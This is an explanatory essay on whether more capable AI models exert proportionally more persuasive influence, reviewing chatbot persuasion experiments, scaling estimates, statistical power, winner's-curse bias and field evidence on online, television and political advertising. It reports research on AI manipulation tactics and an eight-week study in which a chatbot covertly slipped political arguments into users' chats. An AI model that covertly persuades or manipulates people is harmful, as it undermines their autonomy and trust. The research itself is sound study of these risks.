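# Do better AI models persuade more people? Evidence from advertising, recommender systems and chatbot experiments

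## What it would mean for a better model to have more influence

AI systems influence people in two main ways. Recommender systems choose and rank the posts, videos, products and advertisements that a person sees. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text that people read or answer. Both have improved a great deal, and many people think these systems' influence over what people believe, buy and do has grown at a similar pace, or soon will. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in experiments on advertising, social media feeds and chatbots.

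*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI now out-persuades experts, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in controlled conversations. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot slipped arguments about universal basic income into people's everyday chats for eight weeks and moved opinion only about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, trusts the apparent lack of real-world effects over the experiments, and so guesses that current systems are between the median person and the median professional in persuasiveness. Whether this inference is sound depends on what could prevent a capable model from changing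 people's minds.

In most of this research, persuasion means any attempt to shape a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decisions. The paper notes that the two are hard to distinguish in practice. Either can produce a measured change of opinion, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's manipulative tactics separately from the changes in belief and behaviour that follow.

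### How experiments measure influence

To test whether a chatbot changes views on immigration, researchers randomly assign people either to a treated group, which talks to it, or to a control group, which usually watches or discusses something unrelated. If people chose for themselves whether to talk to it, the comparison would probably be misleading, because the two groups would have differed beforehand. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, even in respects nobody thought to measure, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the conversation. The persuasive effect is the average answer in the treated group minus the average in the control group. The subtraction is needed because answers also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a news story or being asked twice.

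Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran an experiment of this kind with 5,198 people. The chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while the control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale relative to the control group. The standard error, 0.027, estimates how much this result would vary from sample to sample. About two standard errors on either side give the 95% confidence interval, from 0.31 to 0.42. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Because this interval excludes zero, chance is a poor explanation for the result. In the same experiment, a video of a human teacher had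 an effect of 0.349, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.41, so the results give no good reason to rank the chatbot above the teacher.

Studies report effects in several units that are easy to confuse. A percentage point is a difference of one between two percentages, or one step on a scale from 0 to 100. If support goes from 40% to 50%, it rises by 10 percentage points, or 25 percent. A 10-point effect on a 0 to 100 agreement scale can come from everyone shifting a little, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

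The standard deviation (SD) measures how much answers vary from person to person, and researchers divide effects by it to compare studies that used different scales. The single open conversation that Velez and colleagues tested had an effect of 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they turned one question into a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, the effect was 21 percentage points. If opinions followed a bell curve, 0.36 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, whereas the eight-week figure of 0.034 SD would move them only to about the 51st. The eight-week figure is also an intention-to-treat effect, which means it averages over everyone randomly assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including the four in ten who never encountered its message. In a laboratory conversation, nearly everyone assigned to the message gets it, so the two kinds of figure measure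 somewhat different things.

### Better at what, and influence over what

A model can be "better" in three senses. Its developers may have used more compute, which is the amount of arithmetic done in training. It may score higher on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, or, if it is a recommender, predict clicks and purchases more accurately. Or its developers may have trained it to persuade, for instance by selecting the replies that changed people's opinions most.

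One model can be more persuasive than another without using more compute. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models in conversations about British politics, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably equal in scale. The versions differed in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. One was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the other. The curve fitted across all the models predicts a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in compute.

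Influence can also mean different things, including changes in people's attitudes and changes in their behaviour. Most experiments record stated attitudes, because a survey can collect them in a minute. Behaviour is harder to observe and often closer to what people worry about. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. In the larger of their two studies, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, and across 15 combinations of model and conversation type the two effects were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). Instructing the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting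 signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.

Fifteen data points give only an imprecise estimate of a correlation. By a standard calculation, that result is compatible with true values from about -0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link may exist. Still, nobody can safely infer a model's effect on behaviour from its effect on opinion.

Then there is the total across a population, which no survey experiment measures and which most public concern is about.

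### From a capable model to a changed population

Chen and colleagues build on a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller: people must receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory studies mostly measure acceptance. With a few more links the chain looks like this:

Influence at scale = number of people × share reached × share who pay attention × average effect on each of them × share of the effect that lasts × share that survives competing messages

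The quality of the message, or of a recommender's selection, works through the other terms, so it is not a separate one. A more capable chatbot should mainly raise the effect on each person who talks to it. A more capable recommender may raise attention directly, since owners often build recommenders to hold attention. Both improvements reach only people who open the app.

The later links can undo much of what the earlier ones achieve. In the immigration experiment, the chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contest with experts after five to ten months and found that an AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. People usually vote or buy some time after the conversation, so the smaller numbers may be the relevant ones. Experiments also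 generally compare a persuasive conversation with no persuasion, whereas a political campaign faces competing messages from opponents. If both sides adopt the same better model, people may hear a great deal more skilled argument, but the balance of opinion may hardly move.

A model's influence depends on how many people talk to it as well as how persuasive it is. In a hypothetical campaign, one million people see a chatbot, 1% of them talk to it, and each conversation raises the chance that a person supports the campaign's policy by 5 percentage points. Those 10,000 conversations would produce about 500 additional supporters. A model twice as persuasive would produce about 1,000, while keeping the old model and getting 3% of people to talk to it would produce about 1,500.

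Attention and persuasiveness multiply, so doubling either one doubles the total, and going from 1% to 3% is a tripling even if it sounds modest. Attention matters more because it can vary more. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An effect of 5 points can perhaps become 10 or 15, but it cannot grow a hundredfold, as reach can.

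The 1% in the example is close to a measured rate. Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar to anyone who would talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, or slightly under 0.9%. The researchers calculate that, at that rate, reaching 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They assume that people who answer an advertisement are as persuadable as paid survey participants, though they doubt this is true. The calculation also dates from 2025 and concerns strangers whom a campaign has to recruit into a chat. People who already use a chatbot every day are easier to reach, though not necessarily on the subject a persuader wants to discuss.

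Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, concludes that being persuasive is the easy part and getting people's attention is the hard part. If that is right, it weakens Linch's inference. An excellent persuader whom hardly anyone listens to would also have little visible effect, so the lack of visible effects is poor evidence of how well AI systems persuade once a conversation starts. Linch's low estimate is easier to defend if persuasion includes capturing attention, as it does in Linch's definition, but the estimate then covers more than the experiments measured.

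### When a gain is proportionate

A proportionate gain is one in which influence rises by the same percentage as capability. The natural measure is a ratio:

Proportionality = percentage change in influence ÷ percentage change in capability

A value of 1 means that model quality and influence rise by the same percentage, and a value below 1 means that influence rises by less. Economists call the same idea elasticity when they describe how demand responds to price.

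Pooling all their models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute goes with 1.59 more percentage points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Returns therefore diminish as compute grows. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes nine extra units and adds 1.59 points, while going from 10 to 100 takes ninety extra units and adds the same amount. For a model whose conversations move opinion by 10 points, a tenfold increase in compute (a rise of 900%) would raise the effect to 11.59 points (a rise of 15.9%). The ratio of the rise in persuasion to the rise in compute is about 0.018, whereas a proportionate increase would give a ratio of 1.

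Persuasiveness could grow steadily over time despite diminishing returns to compute. If developers multiplied compute by ten every two years and the curve held, persuasiveness would rise by 1.59 points every two years for as long as they could afford the increases.

The conclusion also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Many charts of AI progress plot the logarithm of compute, which rises by one each time compute increases tenfold. For example, a model might be trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and its successor with 10²⁶, with the persuasive effect rising from 10 points to 11.59 as before.

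| How capability is counted | Older model | Newer model | Rise in capability | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 900% | 0.018 |
| Logarithm of operations | 25 | 26 | 4% | 4.0 |
| Logarithm of operations, in units of 10²¹ | 4 | 5 | 25% | 0.64 |

The models and the gain in persuasion are the same in every row. Influence grows far less than proportionately with model quality on the first scale, and far more than proportionately on the second. The third scale differs from the second only in the unit of counting, yet on it the gain is less than proportionate. This happens because a logarithm has no true zero. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that temperature in Celsius has the same problem, since 2 °C is warmer than 1 °C but not twice as hot.

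Summary scores of capability share the problem. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch warns that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" estimated by another research group, METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes about half the time. A step from 130 to 135 is therefore a rise of about 4% in Epoch's index and about 100% in METR's time horizon. If influence rose by 10% over the same step, that would be more than twice the percentage rise in Epoch's index but only about a tenth of the rise in METR's time horizon.

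Lewis argues that even the size of the steps on such an index comes from modelling assumptions, so the scores show which model is better but not by how much. Time horizon does have a true zero, but taking it literally has odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 719, so this one update would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in computing combined.

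The objection applies most strongly to claims about capability in general. Compute is only an input to capability, but it has a true zero and a definite unit, as do the votes, purchases and donations that can measure influence. Researchers can test in further experiments whether ten times the compute goes with 1.6 points more persuasion, or whether the higher-ranked model persuades more people. But they can't test whether influence has failed to keep up with capability until someone specifies a scale for each.

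## Why small effects on behaviour need very large experiments

Advertising's influence is very hard to measure, even though purchases have a true zero, which benchmark scores lack, and retailers record them by the million. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 randomised field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, which together spent $2.8 million on digital ads. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide.

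Return on investment is the extra profit an ad brings in, minus the cost of the ad, as a percentage of that cost. An ad that has no effect returns -100%, and one that pays for itself returns 0%. If the confidence interval is 100 percentage points wide, an advertiser whose best estimate is 0% can't rule out losing half the money spent or making a 50% profit.

### A 35-cent effect and a $75 standard deviation

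Ads cost so little per person that they can be profitable even if they barely change what people buy. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, uses median figures from 19 retail experiments at Yahoo to describe a typical campaign, which lasts two weeks and costs $0.14 per person. Lewis and Rao assume the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads must raise sales by $0.35 per person, which yields $0.175 in profit.

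The average customer spends $7 in those two weeks, so an extra $0.35 is a respectable 5% rise. But most customers buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation (SD) of sales is $75, more than ten times the mean. A successful campaign therefore raises sales by 0.0047 SD. The single open conversation that Velez and colleagues tested moved opinion by 0.36 SD, about 77 times as much.

Advertising effects are no easier to detect for other heavily advertised products. Lewis and Rao estimate that a car maker's monthly sales per person have a standard deviation about 20 times the mean, because almost everyone spends nothing and the occasional buyer spends about $30,000.

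### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose *n* people can see an ad and another *n* cannot. The difference between the two groups' average sales has a standard error of SD × √(2/*n*). Making the groups four times as large therefore only halves the error.

By convention, researchers want 80% power at the 5% significance level. An estimate counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would fall short of that line by chance, and power would be 50%. For only a fifth to fall short, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all:

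Effect = 2.8 × SD × √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of people in each group:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × (SD ÷ effect)² ≈ 16 × (SD ÷ effect)²

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) calls this a widely used rule of thumb in universities and industry. Because the rule divides by the square of the effect size, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect, and one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

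The typical campaign needs about 735,000 people in each group (16 × (75 ÷ 0.35)²). This is consistent with Lewis and Rao's calculation that two million people, split evenly, would give about 95% power on a slightly more lenient test. With 200,000 people, the experiment would fail to detect the effect 74% of the time, even though the campaign is a good investment.

### Whether an ad works and whether it pays

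Those 735,000 people per group are enough to detect that the ads raise sales, but the retailer also needs to know whether they raise sales by enough to cover their cost. The typical campaign breaks even if it raises sales by $0.28 per person and earns a 10% return if it raises them by $0.308. Telling those two outcomes apart means detecting a difference of 2.8 cents, which takes 16 × (75 ÷ 0.028)², or about 115 million people in each group. Together, the two groups would include most American adults. The experiment needs about 156 times as many people as before because the difference is 12.5 times smaller than the original 35 cents, and the required sample grows with the square of that ratio.

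Lewis and Rao calculated the statistical power of 25 advertising experiments, and none was large enough to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. The best-placed experiment would have needed seven times as many people, and the median retail experiment 61 times as many. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and ten had enough power to distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect.

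Lewis and Rao imagine an experiment in which an advertiser shows a 30-second ad to a random half of the audience, or 50 million people, during the Super Bowl, the most-watched broadcast in American advertising. Only a company with annual revenue above about $2.1 billion could afford this. But if a company with 50% margins has revenue above about $3.5 billion, its ordinary sales vary too much for it to tell a 10% return from zero. To tell a 5% return from zero, its revenue would have to be below $1.7 billion, so no company could both afford the ad and measure a return that small.

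These results apply to large, established advertisers. A new product that hardly sells has much less noise in its sales, and an ad that pays for itself may double them.

### Comparing two models

A company that replaces one ad-writing model with another faces the same calculation. Suppose model A's ads raise sales by $0.35 per person and model B's by $0.385. The $0.035 difference is a tenth of A's effect, so detecting it takes 100 times as many people as detecting A's effect, or about 73 million per group.

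If model B's effect is larger than model A's by a fraction *g*, detecting the difference takes 1/*g*² times as many people as detecting A's effect. If B is twice as effective, the experiment needs no more people, because the gap between the models is as large as A's whole effect. It needs four times as many people if B is 50% more effective, and 25 times as many if B is 20% more effective. The rule applies to opinions as well as sales. By Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate, ten times the compute would make a 10-point persuasive effect about 16% larger, and detecting that gain would take about 40 times as many people as detecting the original effect.

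| What the experiment must detect | Size in SDs | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of one open chatbot conversation on opinion (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 | 120 |
| The effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | 0.034 | 14,000 |
| Any effect of the typical ad campaign on sales | 0.0047 | 735,000 |
| A 10% advantage of one ad model over another | 0.00047 | 73 million |
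| A 10% return on the campaign rather than 0% | 0.00037 | 115 million |

A company could run an experiment that shows its ads work and still learn almost nothing about which model makes better ones. Say it assigns 735,000 people to no ads, 735,000 to model A's ads and 735,000 to model B's. Even if the estimated gap between the models equalled the true 3.5 cents, the 95% interval would run from about -21 cents to +28 cents, so model B could be anywhere from 60% less effective than model A to 80% more effective.

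A finding of "no significant difference" between an old model and a new one is therefore weak evidence that influence has stopped growing. Empiricrafting's *The fruit fly of organizational decision-making* points out that an A/B test of two ranking algorithms in a recommender system can miss a difference that matters a great deal to the company and its customers. The confidence interval is more informative. If it excludes any gain above 2%, the new model has probably not increased influence much, but if it includes a gain of 80%, the question is still open.

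### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

An underpowered experiment can also mislead when it finds a significant effect. Suppose a retailer tests the typical campaign, whose true effect is $0.35, on 200,000 people. The standard error is about $0.34, so an estimate has to reach $0.66 to be significant. Any experiment that detects the effect will therefore estimate it to be at least 1.9 times its true size. The average significant estimate would be about $0.84, which would lead the retailer to think it had earned a return of 200% instead of 25%.

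Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The ratio is 1.12 at 80% power, but it grows quickly once power falls below 50%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power of the clinical trials it examines at 13%, which implies that significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average.

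When power is below about 10%, significant results often have the wrong sign too, which Gelman and Carlin call a Type S error. The three-group experiment above has about 6% power to tell model A from model B. If it did find a significant difference, that difference would be about eight times too large on average and would favour the worse model about one time in five.

A 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported that rounding the corners of square buttons on a website raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. With so few visits, only a rise of roughly 50% or more could have been statistically significant. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Power Analysis is Essential* that changes of this sort typically moved results by less than 1% in the tens of thousands of A/B tests they had seen. They calculated that detecting even a 2% rise would take over 500,000 users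 per group, and then ran three tests with about two to three million users each. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large replications of popular design changes, with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

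Companies can overestimate their gains in the same way when they use A/B tests to decide what to launch, because a new version is more likely to pass if chance raised its score. Amazon's *Overcoming the winner's curse* explains that adding up the measured gains of everything a company launched will therefore overstate the total improvement, especially when the tests have low power. Picking the best performer has a similar effect, even without a significance threshold. If a company tests ten equally good models, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Chance may account for a good deal of the gains reported over a long series of successive recommender systems.

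Testing the winning version again on new users would correct the exaggerated estimate, but *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes large-scale replication as prohibitively expensive. A cheaper method is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the effect expected from earlier experiments and adjusts noisier estimates more. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), shrinkage only partly corrects the exaggeration and can make it worse if the expected effects are too high.

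Statisticians disagree about how useful Gelman and Carlin's measures are, though not about the inflation itself. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends other tools instead, such as reporting the smallest estimate that could have been significant. In the 200,000-person experiment that figure is $0.66, which shows that the experiment could not have detected a 35-cent effect without exaggerating it.

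Measures of capability can have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that statistically significant differences in accuracy between two language-processing models exaggerate the true difference more when the test set is small or the models are close in accuracy. To estimate whether persuasion rises in proportion to capability, researchers divide the gain in persuasion by the gain in capability. Both gains are noisy, so both need checking.

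### Why observational data are worse

Instead of running such a large experiment, an advertiser may just compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, a data company, who called this comparison a straightforward way to measure an ad's effect and reported a 300% improvement among those who saw the ad.

Advertisers try to show ads to people who are likely to buy. Suppose the people who see the typical campaign would have spent 10% more than people who don't see it anyway. That is a difference of $0.70, or twice the campaign's true effect. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of $1.05 and a return of 275%, and even an ad that did nothing would appear to return 150%.

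Statistical controls for age, income or past purchases can remove some of this difference, but they would have to be almost perfect. The typical campaign accounts for about five millionths of the variation in sales between people. An overlooked factor that accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation can produce a false difference of $1.50 per person, more than four times the real effect. Lewis and Rao also give an example in which the bias is 600 times the ad's effect. That figure is correct only if the people targeted are 10 percentage points more likely to buy, which is much stronger targeting than the "very modest" kind the paper describes.

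More data would shrink the standard error but not the bias, so even with a hundred million people the advertiser would get a very precise but wrong estimate. The same problem arises if a platform gives a new recommender to its keenest users first and then compares them with everyone else.

### Getting more from each experiment

Since the required sample depends on the SD, researchers can also use fewer people if they reduce the noise, for example by adjusting for what each person bought before the experiment. If past purchases predict half the variation in sales, adjusting for them cuts the standard error by 29%, as much as doubling the sample would. In Lewis and Rao's data, this adjustment removed at most 40% of the variation. It would have to remove 99% to cut the standard error tenfold.

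The benefit was much smaller in *When Less Is More* (Johnson, Lewis and Reiley, 2017), where two years of purchase history and demographic data for three million Yahoo users improved precision by only 5%. The ads could not have affected about half of the sales during the campaign, for example because the customer had not yet seen an ad. Dropping those sales improved precision by 31%, equivalent to having 5.3 million users.

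If researchers drop some people and purchases from the treatment group, a fair comparison requires dropping the same kinds from the control group, so they need to know which control users would have seen the ad. Without that information, they can measure only the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to the ad, whether or not they saw it. If only 3% of those people see the ad, an effect of 35 cents on each of them becomes an average of about one cent, and the experiment needs over 800 million people per group. If researchers can identify the relevant 3% in both groups, they need only about 25 million people per group. That gives them 735,000 people in the treatment group who see the ad and 735,000 in the control group who would have seen it.

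Advertisers used to identify these people by showing the control group an ad for a charity. This costs money, and it fails on platforms that learn whom to show each ad to. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) gives the example of a platform that shows a luxury shoe ad to people who like fashion and a sea turtle charity's ad to people who like nature, so the two audiences are no longer comparable.

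Johnson and colleagues propose an alternative in which control users see whatever ads would normally have appeared. When a control user opens a page, the platform also runs a simulated auction that includes the ad being tested. If that ad would have won, the platform records a "ghost ad". They estimate that this method gives advertisers the same precision for a tenth of the spending or less.

Only the platform can record ghost ads, and many platforms don't fully control which ads appear, so they have to predict this for both groups. If the platform shows more ads to people who respond, only the first ad is comparable across the groups. The method can still measure the effect of the whole campaign, but a simple comparison can't show how the effect grows with each extra ad. Ghost ads also don't reduce the $75 SD among people who see the ad, so the 735,000 figure doesn't change.

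Two targeting models choose different audiences, so researchers can't simply compare the people who saw model A's ads with the people who saw model B's. They can compare everyone assigned to A with everyone assigned to B, though this is much noisier, or compare each model's audience with its own ghost-ad control group.

Measuring sales for longer may not help either, because an ad's effect usually fades while the noise in sales keeps accumulating. Lewis and Rao show that adding another week makes the effect harder to detect if that week's effect is less than half the average of the earlier weeks. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the third week is worth including only if its effect is at least 1.75%. Researchers therefore tend to stop after a few weeks, and lasting effects are especially hard to measure.

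Another option is to measure something less noisy, such as clicks. Even with millions of users, Vermeer and colleagues lacked the statistical power to study revenue or purchases, so they used clicks and additions to the shopping basket. However, a model that gets 10% more clicks may not produce 10% more sales. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) points out that some people who click would have bought anyway, and that others later buy in a shop without ever clicking.

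The most powerful remedy is to pool many experiments. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, combined 432 experiments on Google's display network, with 2.2 billion observations, and left almost no doubt that ads increase conversions on average. Pooling is less helpful to an advertiser who wants to know the effect of one particular campaign. Lewis and Rao note that the campaign's own experiment is so noisy that the best estimate of its effect would stay close to the average from the other experiments.

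Averaging results across experiments may be enough to compare models. A hundred experiments, each just large enough to detect model A's effect, would together have the power to detect a 10% advantage for model B. Each experiment would have to assign people at random to both models. If A and B were tested with different advertisers or in different years, the difference between the models could not be separated from everything else that had changed.

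## What large field experiments show about the effect of advertising

Advertisers in the United States spent $256 billion in 2019, including $66 billion on television, according to figures quoted in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021). Few industries have had as much money or practice at changing what people do, so the size of advertising's effects is a useful benchmark for any new method of persuasion. A single campaign rarely gives a precise estimate, but researchers have now pooled enough campaigns to estimate the average effect roughly.

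### Online ads

Johnson and colleagues pooled 432 Google experiments from the summer of 2015, which lasted 20 days on average and had about 4 million users each. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 17% and conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, by 8%. Both figures come from comparing people who saw the ads with similar people from whom Google withheld them. The estimates for conversions ran from -9% at the 10th percentile to 83% at the 90th. Much of that spread is probably noise, since only 53 of the 184 experiments that recorded conversions showed a statistically significant increase.

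Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and had 7.3 million users. The median lift was 29% for early steps such as viewing a product page, 18% for middle steps such as adding an item to a basket, and 5% for final steps such as buying or registering. In absolute terms, the median effect on final steps was about two extra conversions per 10,000 people who saw the ads. A 5% lift can still be profitable, since the same rise in sales would earn Lewis and Rao's typical Yahoo campaign a 25% return.

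Ads increase purchases less than they increase browsing because the extra visitors they bring in are less keen to buy than the people who would have come anyway. In the Google experiments, a 10% rise in visits went with a median rise of about 5% in conversions. An advertiser who assumed that sales rise in proportion to visits would therefore credit the ads with about twice their real effect on sales.

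Ads can also make people visit a website sooner without increasing the total number of visits. Johnson and colleagues followed 89 campaigns for four weeks after they ended. The median campaign gained no further visitors in that time. In about a third of the campaigns, the lift in visits shrank, which suggests that the ads had only led some people to visit earlier.

Both samples consist of fairly large campaigns whose advertisers chose to run an experiment, and these advertisers may be better or worse at advertising than others. Google also gave Johnson and colleagues no information about the advertisers or their campaigns, so they couldn't check whether better-targeted campaigns had larger effects.

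### The same campaigns without a control group

Many advertisers estimate the effect of their ads from ordinary campaign records instead of running an experiment. To find out how wrong such estimates are, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control groups from their Facebook experiments. They compared people who saw each ad with people who were eligible to see it but didn't, and adjusted statistically for differences between the two groups.

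The researchers had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including age, interests, recent purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond to the ad. One method, propensity score matching, uses this information to estimate each person's chance of seeing the ad, then compares people who saw it with people who didn't but had about the same chance. The other, double machine learning, also predicts who would convert, and is designed to remove biases that ordinary machine learning introduces when estimating causal effects.

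| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases and other final steps, the median estimate was nearly five times the true figure with the better method and almost thirteen times with matching. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) had earlier examined 15 Facebook experiments. In half of them, the estimated lift in purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method the researchers used.

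These methods fail because of how platforms choose ads. Each time a user opens a page, Facebook holds an auction based on each advertiser's bid and how likely the user is to respond. The result depends on details of that moment that the platform doesn't usually store, so nobody can adjust for them afterwards. Gordon and colleagues think the data are more of a problem than the statistical models, and that advertisers, who have much less data than Facebook, would do no better.

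Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found a similar problem with search advertising in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, a field experiment at eBay. eBay had been paying for ads shown when people searched for its name or for products it sold. When it switched off the ads on its own name, people mostly clicked on the unpaid link to eBay instead. Ads on product searches won some new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway, so the average return was negative.

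Better targeting can make this bias worse, because it shows the ads to people who were even more likely to buy anyway. Consistent with this, Gordon and colleagues' methods did better on campaigns that looked broadly for new customers than on campaigns aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. If an advertiser reports that AI has improved the performance of its ads, the improvement may therefore reflect better prediction of who will buy rather than greater influence, unless the figure comes from a randomised test.

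### Television

Shapiro and colleagues couldn't randomise television ads, so they looked for variation that was close to random. Advertisers buy up to 80% of television slots well in advance, often in bulk, and buy leftover slots later. As a result, the number of ads people in Denver see for a brand of soup in a given week is partly accidental. The researchers combined viewing figures from 2010 to 2014 with weekly sales of 288 leading grocery and household brands at 12,671 stores. They compared sales when a local market had more or fewer ads than usual, after allowing for the store, the season and national trends.

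This method could overstate the effect of ads if companies bought extra ads in places where they already expected sales to rise that week. As a check, the researchers compared counties on either side of the border between two television markets, where shoppers are similar but see different numbers of ads. The results were almost the same.

The 288 estimates are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in sales for each 1% increase in advertising. The median brand had a long-run elasticity of 0.014, so doubling its advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lack of data doesn't seem to explain these results, because the median was even lower, at 0.0085, among brands with enough data to have a reasonable chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05.

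Assuming manufacturers make 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, the median brand earned back 43 cents for each dollar it spent on television ads. About a third of brands made a profit on their ads. The return on a single week's ads was lower, at 12 cents per dollar, because they added little to the effect of ads in other weeks. Among brands whose ads had a positive estimated effect, better writing or targeting would have to make the median brand's ads 5.4 times as effective for a week's advertising to break even, unless it also made them cheaper.

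Shapiro and colleagues suggest why companies would waste so much money for so long. Managers may fear for their jobs if their campaigns are shown not to work, or they may believe inflated estimates like those from comparisons without a control group. Some companies may also advertise for reasons other than sales. Nearly all the brands were well established, so the results may not apply to new products, which people first have to hear about.

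### Political ads

Votes are secret, so researchers usually ask people how they intend to vote or check public records of whether they voted. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people, run in 29 weeks between March and November 2016. Some participants saw real ads from the American presidential campaign, and others saw a car insurance ad. The political ads moved opinions of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about -0.7 to 2.1, so the effect on voting intentions could be zero.

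A small average effect could hide large effects on some audiences. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between swing states and other states, between attack ads and positive ads, or between the early and late campaign. Some weeks produced striking results, and the largest positive estimate was 0.43 points, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. But each week's sample had only one or two thousand people, and the estimates varied no more than would be expected by chance. If journals had published only the statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen a few large effects and probably come up with theories to explain them.

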